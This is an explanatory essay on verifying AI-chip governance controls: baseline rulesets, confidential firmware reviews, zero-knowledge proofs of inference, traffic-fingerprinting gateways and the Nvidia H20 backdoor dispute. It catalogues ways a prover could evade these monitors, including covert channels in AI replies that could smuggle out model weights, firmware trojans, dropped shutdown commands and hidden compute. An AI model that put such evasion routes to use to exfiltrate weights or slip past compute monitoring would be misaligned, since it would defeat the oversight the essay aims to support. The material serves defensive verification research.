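A baseline ruleset is a restricted mode that a device returns to when its licence or current rules expire. It would allow some computation, perhaps at reduced speed, and nobody could revoke it. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights because it would guarantee owners a certain amount of small-scale computing whatever the approvers decided. Lost keys and deadlocked negotiations would also do less damage, since the devices would slow down instead of stopping.

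The baseline is difficult to set because regulators lose most of their influence if it allows too much, and owners get little protection if it allows too little. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being confined to the baseline indefinitely, because those states would still want to develop frontier AI.

A security flaw in a baseline could also be permanent. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could patch it without the users' cooperation. If a baseline meant to block large training runs let some through by mistake, an owner could deliberately let the licence expire and then train a model in the baseline mode. Newer firmware would not prevent this. The risk would be smaller if the baseline relied on a simple physical limit, such as a slow link to other chips, than if it had to classify workloads. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be too difficult for early versions of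 flexHEG.

A ratchet, which allows rules to become only more permissive, is easier to build. Developers could achieve much the same effect by making all updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. This would protect owners from future abuse. But the first version would have to be strict enough to cover risks nobody had yet discovered, and owners could refuse any update that fixed a loophole.

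### Replacing the hardware

When no update can repair a flaw, the only remedy left is to replace the chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a new hardware feature would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. This includes one to four years to add the feature to all the leading designs. It then takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new generation goes on sale for the old one to stop being useful at the frontier, an estimate based on figures from the research group Epoch AI.

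The second part assumes that total AI computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. If growth slows, the old chips will remain a significant share of the total for longer. The first part could be shorter for a small correction, such as Nintendo's factory fix, than for a new feature. Displaced chips still work, and an owner who benefits from a flaw has good reason to keep them. A hardwired signature scheme therefore has to stay secure through the design period and for as long as the chips remain useful.

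Adding separate components to existing chips would be faster, although an attacker may find them easier to disconnect. Using firmware is faster still, but it relies on the chips' existing protection.

In a post on the considerations and limitations of hardware mechanisms, Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, argues that software or firmware may often be enough. The long replacement times support this view when a regulator needs a control soon and mainly has to deter companies that fear getting caught. Nvidia's limiter remained partly effective after the faulty release because it used several checks. The argument is weaker for a state that openly breaks an agreement, since it can refuse every repair.

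## What can a verifier establish when the source code is secret?

Chip makers keep their code private to protect trade secrets, and their governments may object to letting a rival study it. Publishing the code could also help attackers find flaws, including some that no update can repair.

Testing a chip from outside can't replace reading its code. A hidden function in the firmware, like a hardware trojan, might unlock the chip only when it receives one particular 128-bit number. A tester who tried 10¹⁸ numbers would cover about 3 in every 10²¹ possibilities and would almost certainly miss the one that unlocks the chip.

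Random tests are better at measuring ordinary errors. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the chip fails on at most 0.1 per cent of inputs chosen the same way. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. The hidden function might also wait for a certain date, or stay inactive whenever the chip seems to be under test, as Volkswagen's engine software did.

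### Review by a laboratory

A chip maker that won't publish its code may still show it to a laboratory that promises to keep it confidential. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, launched a programme for such reviews called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). Microsoft, which helped introduce the programme with Google, says that earlier audits usually gave assurance only to the data-centre company involved.

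Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the procedure from a reviewer's side:

1. The maker supplies internal documents and circuit diagrams, and gives the reviewer access to its engineers. The reviewer writes or checks a threat model, which sets out the attacks the product should withstand.
2. The reviewer looks for flaws in each component, which can include reading the firmware's source code. More demanding reviews also examine how the components interact, and the most demanding add physical attacks.
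3. The maker receives a detailed confidential report, fixes what it can and asks for a retest.
4. If the maker requests it, the reviewer prepares a short report for publication.

These reviews can find flaws that matter for on-chip controls. In one product, Kondziela and colleagues' firm found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected mode, which could have let an attacker use one to break into the other. In another, the reviewers quickly showed that someone could plausibly bypass secure boot by disturbing the main chip. NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips, for Microsoft and published a 71-page report with findings about Caliptra's read-only code. For reviews that cover physical attacks, IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends also examining the hardware description code.

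A published report shows that a particular firm examined a particular version of the firmware. It doesn't certify that the firmware is secure, because S.A.F.E. has no pass or fail. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a companion standard, released in January 2026, that adds requirements for each type of device. The maker still decides whether to publish, so when no report is published, an outsider can't tell whether the product was never reviewed or was reviewed and did badly.

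The verifier has to trust the reviewer's skill and honesty, even though the maker may be paying for the review. It also needs evidence that a given chip runs the reviewed version. Attestation can provide this if the public report includes the firmware's hash. Each new release needs another review, although the reviewer can focus on the changes.

### Studying the compiled firmware

A verifier without the source code may still obtain the compiled firmware. Nvidia usually bundles the H100's main control firmware with its drivers, so outsiders can get the files. A program called a disassembler can turn such a file into processor instructions if the maker hasn't encrypted it. The instructions lack the names and comments that make source code readable, so the verifier has to work out what each part does.

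The analyst can find things that tests would miss. For example, firmware that reacts to a secret 128-bit number must contain instructions that check for it. Even if the programmer stored only a hash of the number, the analyst could see that some input leads to a hidden function. A deliberate mistake, such as a buffer overflow that only its author knows about, is much harder to recognise. The download also doesn't include code in read-only memory.

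Gu and colleagues studied the H100 mostly by watching how other software communicated with its closed firmware. They added logging to Nvidia's open-source drivers, loaded modified libraries alongside the closed programs, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents.

In one experiment, Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million locations through which a server's main processor can reach the chip's control registers. About 8 per cent returned a non-zero value with confidential computing off, but only 1,042, or 0.02 per cent, did with it on. This is good evidence that Nvidia's protection blocks most access, as the company says it does. But Nvidia hasn't explained what those 1,042 locations do, and the researchers consider them a security concern.

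They also found that the driver and the chip encrypt the contents of their commands but leave some bookkeeping data exposed. Someone who controls the server might therefore reorder, repeat or drop commands. If an on-chip control relied on a command from the driver to stop the chip, dropping that command could defeat the control.

It also remained unclear which processor handles attestation, because Nvidia engineers named one in a talk and the company's patents describe another. Gu and colleagues could only speculate about how the chip protects programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, because the relevant software is closed-source.

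A study like this can prove that a flaw exists, and the verifier doesn't have to trust the researchers, because anyone with the same equipment can repeat their experiments. But it can't prove that there are no other flaws.

### Joint inspection on sealed computers

A chip maker might let a rival's software examine its source code if the code never leaves the building. Cankaya's design for verifying AI workloads includes an isolated auditing environment with at least three small groups of computers. The prover trusts one group, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies a third. Every group receives the same data, and an answer leaves the environment only if their outputs match.

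Cankaya intends this environment for records of AI workloads, but it could also be used for source code:

1. The maker loads the source code, the tools for compiling it and any formal proof that it is correct.
2. Each group of computers compiles the code and compares the hash with the one in the chip's attestation report.
3. Each group checks the proof against a specification that both sides have read, or runs an agreed program that searches for flaws.
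4. The groups compare their answers and release a pass or a fail.

A pass would show that the attested firmware came from code that met the agreed checks. Each side would need to trust only its own computers and the isolation of the room, although the verifier would still depend on the chip to report its firmware accurately. CIVET, an information barrier for warhead inspections, is a precedent from arms control that runs jointly developed software on simple hardware.

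The maker's main worry is that the answers could leak secrets. Cankaya cites a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply reveals at most two bits, so 1,000 replies reveal at most 2,000 bits, which is very little source code but enough for seven 256-bit keys. A rigged computer could also leak a bit through a deliberate failure. The two sides would therefore need to limit the number of questions and failures, and the maker should keep its keys out of the room. The verifier's worry is that the maker could hide instructions in the files to mislead an AI auditor.

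### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a prover can convince a verifier that a calculation gives a certain result without revealing the secret data that went into it. More precisely, the prover shows that it knows a secret w for which

C(x, w) = y,

where C is a public calculation, x is its public input and y is its public output. For an AI model, x might be a prompt, w the model's parameters and y the reply. The prover publishes a commitment to the parameters in advance, which works like a hash and stops it from switching models later.

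The verifier needs to trust only the cryptography and its own checking program, not the chip, its firmware or its maker, because the chip can't produce a valid proof for a wrong reply. But the proof covers only one calculation, so it gives no evidence of what the chip did an hour later or what the other chips in the building were doing.

Proving times have fallen quickly. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented another system and compared it with FlashProve.

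| System | Model parameters | Tokens proved per second on one chip | Hides the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 | Yes |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | No |

Proving every reply with FlashProve would still take 70 to 95 times as much computation as running the model normally (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long. But if a verifier asked for proofs of only one reply in 10,000, the prover's computation would rise by less than 1 per cent.

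Cankaya's estimates, which use the zkLLM figures, are therefore out of date. A prover needs about 11,000 proofs, none showing a violation, to establish with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.03 per cent of replies broke the rules. Cankaya calculated that producing them would take 100 chips one day. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could produce about 9,400 proofs a day, though each would cover only 1,024 tokens.

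Each FlashProve proof also checks only one token by default, the model's most likely continuation of the text before it. FlashProve doesn't check the random sampling that many services use to vary their replies, and it doesn't detect when a provider cuts a reply short. Sable checks the whole reply, including the sampling, but each proof reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's parameters, so Sable is better suited to models that are already public.

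Both systems produce proofs about an integer version of the model, whereas AI chips normally use numbers with fractional parts and round them. Sable's integer version of one model agreed with the original on the most likely token in 86.3 per cent of positions. A provider would therefore have to serve the integer version for the proofs to match its replies.

Proofs of training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that its proofs of a 512-token sample took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion parameters. At the slower rate, proving a training run of a trillion tokens one sample at a time would take about 8,000 years, so a verifier would have to check a small number of randomly chosen samples.

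In principle, a chip maker could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has both source code that compiles to firmware with a published hash and a valid formal proof that this code meets a public specification. The calculation C would then include a compiler and a proof checker, so the zero-knowledge proof would take far more computation than checking the code directly.

### Checking the data that goes in and out

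Cankaya's overall design, which uses the network taps and optical splitters described earlier, treats the AI chips and all the code on them as a black box. The verifier checks whether the data leaving a group of chips matches the work that the prover declares. For one customer's request, the procedure is:

1. The request enters through a network cable and the reply leaves by the same route. A fixed-function tap on the cable hashes all the traffic in batches, and can't tell which batch contains the request.
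2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The prover recomputes them to check the tap, and keeps the original data.
3. The prover writes a manifest, a list of what each range of hashes contains.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them to the auditing environment through a one-way link.
5. The prover supplies the matching data and the details needed to repeat the computation.
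6. Each side's own computers check the data against the hashes and the manifest. They then run the declared model on the request, compare the result with the recorded reply, and apply the agreed rules, for instance that the model is on an approved list.
7. The computers compare their verdicts and release a short result to both sides if they agree.

The prover can't rewrite the record after a challenge, because the new data would have a different hash. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover fails the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different reply, the two sides investigate, because the prover may have lied about the model or there may have been a technical fault. If their computers disagree, they also investigate, and no result leaves the room.

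Repeating the computation takes fast hardware, and a state may have no fast AI chip it trusts. Cankaya suggests pairing a small trusted computer with an untrusted AI chip. The small computer gives the chip the inputs but withholds the recorded reply, so the chip can't copy it. A chip with secret firmware can therefore help check another one. The method could fail if both chips contained the same hidden function and made the same false calculation, which is one reason Cankaya wants the groups of computers to come from different suppliers.

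Random checks work better here than in ordinary testing because they sample the work the prover did, instead of every input that someone might send. After 3,000 clean checks, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of the declared work was false, however large the data centre is. But in Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1 per cent of those is 17 million. Checks on this scale could expose a large hidden operation but would probably miss a few thousand fraudulent messages.

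### Fingerprinting a whole cluster

A dishonest prover could try to get the results of forbidden work past the taps by hiding them in permitted traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at the edge of a data centre, designed to prevent this. The gateway hashes the contents of each packet, the small unit in which networks send data. It also rewrites the parts of the packet's header that a sender can choose freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that the prover can't hide a message in their timing.

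Some header fields must be unpredictable for security, but whoever chose the random values could use them to send a message. The gateway therefore uses a coin-flip protocol. The prover's device and the verifier's device each commit to a secret random number, for example by publishing a hash of it, and then reveal it. The gateway compares the two numbers bit by bit, recording a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. If either number is truly random, so is the result, and neither side can control it.

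The table shows Cankaya and colleagues' estimates for some of the remaining hidden channels. The packet figure is for a single 100-gigabit link, and the others are for a cluster of 200,000 chips.

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Time to send a 1-terabyte model | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small choices between words in AI replies | 40 megabits per second | 2.3 days | Exact repetition of the computation |
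| Number of packets sent every 10 milliseconds | 1.9 kilobits per second | 133 years | A fixed number of packets for each connection |
| Faked hardware failures | 1 kilobit per day | 22 million years | Checks for suspicious failure rates |

The order of packets from different connections could carry much more than their number, so the gateway would also impose a fixed order.

AI replies are the largest channel because a verifier that tolerates rounding differences gives the prover some freedom to encode a message in its choice of words. The estimate assumes this freedom is about 0.1 bits per token.

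*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring this freedom. If the declared computation gives a token a probability of q, the token can carry about −log₂ q bits of unexplained information. That is about 0.014 bits for a token with a probability of 99 per cent and 6.6 bits for one with a probability of 1 per cent. The verifier could add up these amounts and limit the total.

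Cankaya argues that a computation can be repeated exactly if the prover records the type of chip, the model's parameters, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes during normal use. Cankaya has demonstrated this in software for a model with 4 billion parameters. The verifier needs to know how the chip rounds and in what order it adds numbers. If the maker keeps this secret, the verifier can work it out through experiments or run the computation on the same type of chip.

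### What remains unproven

Both designs depend on guards, cameras and inspections to stop data from bypassing the taps. A prover might, for instance, send radio signals through the walls or electrical signals along the power cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, where Cankaya works, estimates that enclosures, sensors and jamming could limit such leaks to a few kilobits per second for less than 1 per cent of a cluster's cost. At 9 kilobits per second, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take 28 years. The estimate comes from a three-week study, so engineers would need to test it before anyone relied on it.

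The verifier also can't use taps to learn about data centres it doesn't know exist. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem outside the scope of their paper, but it would be a serious gap in any treaty, because a state could obey the rules at its declared sites and break them elsewhere.

A prover could also hide work whose results fit into a few bits, for example by running a forbidden experiment and smuggling out only whether it succeeded. To catch this, the verifier needs evidence of how busy the chips are as well as what they send. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses readings from an external power meter to calculate an upper limit on hidden computation, and tests the method on Nvidia's A100.

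Nobody has yet built and attacked a complete system of this kind. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built similar traffic filters that run at that speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. But those filters had to satisfy only one owner, and it's unclear how well the mutual checks would withstand a state that could practise its attacks on a copy. The two sides would also need to agree on how to distinguish cheating from a malfunction. Otherwise, a cheater could blame every failed check on a malfunction, or a real malfunction could end the treaty.

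### What each verifier could obtain

A domestic regulator has the most options, because it can make access to the code a condition of sale. It could choose the laboratory, read the full confidential report and require operators to show through attestation that their chips run the reviewed firmware. This should deter companies that fear getting caught, although Ansari thinks attestation on AI chips needs more research before regulators can depend on it. A regulator in a small country would have less leverage over a foreign chip maker and might get only the short public report.

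A rival state has little reason to trust the other side's laboratories, or attestation reports that depend on an American company's keys. It can study compiled firmware, but it may prefer to exploit any flaw it finds rather than report it. Monitoring traffic is more promising because each side relies on its own computers. If the monitoring worked as designed, and both states accepted the guards and inspectors, the rival could establish that declared data centres sent out very little except the results of declared work, but not that the chips had no backdoors.

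A chip's owner wants to know that the chip won't spy on it or shut down. Very large customers can negotiate their own audits, while others depend on published reviews and independent research. Because the owner controls the building, it can isolate its chips so that a spying function can't send data out. It can also rerun samples of their work on another manufacturer's chips to look for deliberate errors. Neither measure would stop a kill switch that reacts to a date or to a phrase in an ordinary request. An owner that can't rule out such a switch could divide important work between chips from different manufacturers, so that no single manufacturer could stop all of it.

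## Does the distinction still hold without the source code?

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less advanced AI chip that the company sold in China. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain itself and submit "relevant proof materials" (Xinhua, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025).

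The regulator did not name the experts, but it may have meant people who spoke to Reuters a few months earlier. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, said then that much of the technology for tracking was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed.

Foster and Nvidia could both be right. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, which holds a secret identity key that a location check could use. The H20 may therefore be able to support tracking but have firmware that doesn't use that ability. "This chip doesn't report its location" would then be a correctness claim, which a firmware update could make false, while "This chip can't help anyone locate it" would be a design claim that is probably untrue.

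The same applies to remote shutdown. Petrie's 2024 licensing proposal relied on a firmware update that would stop existing chips from computing without permission. If that is feasible, new firmware could give a chip a kill switch without any special circuit. Nvidia makes consent the test, arguing that optional software under the user's control, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, is not a hardware backdoor. The distinction is fair, but users can consent only to what they know about, and most of Nvidia's firmware is closed source.

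The summons carried no penalty. Geopolitechs puts the maximum company fine for failing to fix security defects at 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for Nvidia. A formal security review would have been more serious. The US memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, less than two months after it began, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products. With the H20, the authorities sent notices discouraging companies from using the chip, especially for government work (Bloomberg Government, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025). A year later, China let in the first of Nvidia's more powerful H200s under case-by-case import licences, but Chinese-made chips had by then taken much of the market (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

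When Nvidia announced its fleet-monitoring software in December 2025, it added "hardware tracking technology" to the list of things it says its chips do not contain. On 3 December 2026, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed this software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect and prevent smuggling. The two statements are compatible because customers install the software themselves. But this means the denial covers only the hardware, so a Chinese buyer who worries about being located has little reason to be reassured by it.

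### Evidence that something is absent

One working example would prove that the H20 has a backdoor, but no single test could rule one out. The regulator gave no example in its statement, and Nvidia has cited no audit in its public statements.

Readers of a short note on the dispute by the security expert Bruce Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), discussed what an owner could check. Clive Robinson pointed out that an order to shut down has to arrive by radio or by wire, and that a careful owner can block both. A designer could get around this by making the chip stop unless it regularly receives a signal, which is how the embedded off-switch works. Robinson thought such a requirement would be obvious. An owner could look for it by running a few chips in isolation. If they still work after 60 days, they don't need the signal more often than that, but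 they could still need it every 90 days.

Another reader suggested grinding down random samples, layer by layer, and comparing them with chips known to be good. This might expose chips that someone altered on the way to China. But if Nvidia had put a backdoor in the design, every H20 would contain it, leaving no good H20 to compare against. An H100 would be a poor substitute because the two chips are supposed to differ.

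What secrecy does to each kind of guarantee can be stated exactly. Let K be the set of all combinations of a chip H and a program s that fit everything the verifier has seen. To establish a correctness guarantee, the verifier has to show that

P(H, s) for every pair (H, s) in K.

To establish a design guarantee, it has to show that

P(H, s) for every chip H that appears in K, and for all s.

The second condition is harder for a chip to meet, and only evidence about the hardware, not the firmware, can help. If the verifier knows nothing about the inside of the chip, K contains chips both with and without backdoors, and neither condition holds.

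### Hardware is written as code too

The secrecy of chip designs is the start of a good argument that the distinction collapses without the source code. A verifier is supposed to be able to rely on a design guarantee without reading code, but designers write a chip's logic in hardware description code, which chip makers also keep secret. A verifier who hasn't seen that code can't check against it the claim that the hardware has no means to do something.

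The Clipper chip, which NVIDIA often cites as a warning against built-in controls, is another example of this problem. The US National Security Agency introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting the government read them. Its algorithm was secret, and the hardware resisted tampering. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a flaw by experimenting with the finished device. Each message carried a field that gave the government access, and only a 16-bit checksum showed whether the field was valid. A user could try random fields until the chip accepted one, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then send messages the government couldn't read. Although the control was in hardware, it had the kind of mistake people expect in software, and users couldn't examine the design.

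Code in read-only memory is also hard to classify as software or hardware. A processor executes it like any other software, but no update can change it, so it is as permanent as hardware. An inspector with a microscope might be able to read every bit of the memory, but would still have to work out what the program does.

Even a verifier who can read the code may not be reading what the factory built. The compiler backdoor that Ken Thompson described in 1984 takes three steps:

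1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. The attacker changes it again, so that whenever it compiles a new version of the compiler, it inserts both of these changes.
3. The attacker compiles and installs this version, then deletes both changes from the source code.

From then on, every new compiler inherits the backdoor. Thompson added that such tampering gets harder to detect at lower levels, such as microcode, the instructions that control a processor's internal operation.

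Chip designers depend on a similar series of tools. A corrupted program for turning hardware description code into a netlist could add a trojan to every design that contains a signature checker, and an auditor who read only the code would approve the result. David A. Wheeler developed a defence for compilers called diverse double-compiling. Someone compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted and builds are reproducible, the final file should match it exactly. Chip designers can similarly use another supplier's tool to compare the netlist with the code. But all of these checks require the source code, so when it is secret, only the maker can perform them.

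Finally, many design guarantees include a claim about everything the verifier hasn't seen. For example, a bandwidth cap depends on the chip having no other fast link. The verifier also can't safely assume that a part has only its intended use. In 2020 the security researcher Mordechai Guri showed that software could make a computer's memory emit signals in the Wi-Fi band, although the computer had no Wi-Fi hardware. Someone who had checked the parts and certified that the machine had no radio transmitter would have missed what a program could do with them.

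### What secrecy leaves intact

Guri's signals carried at most about 100 bits per second, though, which is one ten-thousandth of the 1-megabit cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest for a group of AI chips. The signals disproved the claim that no data can leave by radio, but a claim that no more than a megabit per second can leave would still have been true. A limit on quantity can still hold after a few unexpected paths are found, whereas one such path is enough to disprove a claim that none exists.

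Some quantities can also be limited from outside the chip. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that the greatest rate at which a noisy channel can reliably carry data is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the range of frequencies that the channel lets through, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. Suppose the only cable leaving a sealed group of chips passes through a filter with a range of 100 kilohertz, and the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise. The cable can then carry about 1 megabit per second, whatever the chips and their software do. A cheater who doubled the signal's power would gain only about 100 kilobits per second. Real filters are imperfect, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody bypassed this one, but they wouldn't have to read a line of Nvidia's code.

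This moves the guarantee from the AI chip to a part that people can understand. The H in the formula now stands for the filter, a glass splitter, or a small interlock with a published design. Everything the maker keeps secret joins the programs and devices that the guarantee already covers. The argument that the distinction collapses relies on the assumption that the secret chip itself must provide the guarantee, which is not true for some properties.

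Thompson's attack is also less of a threat to such parts. It works against people who examine source code and assume the product matches it. Someone who X-rays a finished package and finds no contacts for a fast link is examining the product itself, so the designers' tools don't matter.

Another argument for keeping the distinction is that a check of a fixed circuit stays useful longer than a check of firmware that can be updated. Suppose a maker releases new firmware four times a year for five years, and each release has a 2 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw that reviewers miss. The chance that at least one of the 20 releases has such a flaw is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Reviewers of a fixed circuit would run the 2 per cent risk once, though they would still need to confirm that later batches of chips match the design. Outsiders are in a worse position when the firmware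 is secret, because a new hash in an attestation report shows that something has changed but not what.

A design guarantee also needs fewer assumptions, since a hidden circuit threatens both kinds of guarantee but hidden firmware threatens only correctness guarantees. This is a good reason to prefer a design guarantee when the hardware is the same, but not to prefer every fixed circuit to every program. A thousand lines of published code on a simple published processor may deserve more trust than a signature-checking circuit whose design is secret.

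These arguments convince me less about chips in general than about a few simple parts of them.

Secrecy doesn't change which kind of guarantee a chip provides, but it often prevents the verifier from finding out which kind it is. Buyers of the A800, for example, had only Nvidia's word that nobody could program the chip to go faster.

### Three controls and three levels of access

The table applies both arguments to a bandwidth cap set at the factory, an embedded off-switch and a flexHEG count of floating-point operations (FLOP). Each cell shows whether the verifier could establish that the control works, given its level of access. With full access, the verifier can read all the firmware and hardware description code, see the layout and take sample chips apart. With partial access, it can see the code and design of the control but not of the rest of the AI chip. With no access, it can only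 run, measure and X-ray finished chips.

| Control | Full access | Partial access | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth cap | Yes. An auditor can trace every connection that leaves the chip and compare samples with the layout. | Mostly. The design of the links shows their top speed, and X-rays can reveal unexpected contacts. | Sometimes. X-rays can show that a link has no outside contacts, but not that a factory setting is permanent. |
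| Embedded off-switch | Mostly. An auditor can prove the circuit correct and check that every route passes through it, but might miss a subtle change by the foundry. | Partly. The circuit can be proved correct, but the routes through the rest of the chip are hidden. | No. Tests can show that the chip stops without a licence, but not that no secret input unlocks it. |
| FLOP count | Mostly, for one version of the firmware. A new version needs a new check. | Partly. The code that combines the counts can be proved correct, but each count starts in a closed chip. | No. The verifier can only calculate an upper limit. |

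Verifying the bandwidth cap depends least on access to the source code, because most of the evidence for the cap is on the outside of the chip. If the maker has left out the contacts for a fast link, the verifier hardly needs the code. If the maker has included the contacts but disabled the link, a verifier without access to the code is in the same position as the A800's buyers, and would do better to limit the cable's bandwidth.

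With only partial access to the design, a verifier could miss a serious flaw in the off-switch. Suppose the published blocks are perfect, but 5 per cent of the chip's computing units can work without sending data through any of them. An operator with 100,000 unlicensed chips would then have the equivalent of 5,000 working ones. The verifier could find this flaw only by studying the part of the design that the maker most wants to protect.

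The FLOP count has a similar weakness, since a closed chip might report too few operations to the open processor beside it. But even a verifier with no access can calculate the most operations the chips could have performed. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 1,000 of them would need at least 116 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, or about 58 days in a faster 8-bit mode. If the verifier knows that a site has only 1,000 such chips and has run them for a month, it can rule out a training run above the threshold there without trusting any counter. This limit depends on the maker's figure for the chip's top speed, but power use would probably reveal a chip that secretly ran ten times as fast. The method can't rule out such a training run at a site with 100,000 chips, which could pass the threshold in little more than a day.

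### Checkable from outside

In the last column of the table, the off-switch does no better than the FLOP count, although its designers meant it to work without updatable code. A verifier without access might therefore find it more useful to ask whether it can check a property from outside the chip.

When deciding what evidence to demand in a negotiation, it is more useful to ask whether a verifier can check a claim without the source code than whether the guarantee rests on design or correctness. The two questions sort the controls differently. A verifier can confirm that a link is missing or that an optical cable is one-way. A verifier can also confirm that an AI model's reply is correct, even though the reply depends on software, by repeating the computation or checking a zero-knowledge proof. But a verifier can't check closed licensing firmware this way, or confirm that a chip has no kill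 switch, even if no program could ever trigger one.

However, speed tests today cannot distinguish a chip with no fast link from one whose firmware holds its fast link back, and a firmware update could make the second chip faster. Whether a test result still applies after an update depends on whether the limit is a design guarantee or a correctness guarantee. Outside checks show only what a chip has done so far, so a verifier who relies on them alone has to keep measuring.

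The outside test also doesn't show whether a control will fail on every chip at once or on one chip at a time. Its results change as equipment improves, since a better X-ray machine could let people check a circuit that nobody can check now, even if the circuit stays the same.

US legislators have not adopted either test. Rehman quotes the March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, which accepts any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism" as well as physical ones. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft also prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. This might reassure foreign customers about American law, but they still could not confirm that a closed chip complied with it. Transformer argues that Nvidia worries about both backdoors and tracking because this lack of trust could reduce its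 market share.

According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. If it became law, the chips would openly have a shutdown mechanism, but Chinese buyers would still have to find out whether they also had hidden ones.
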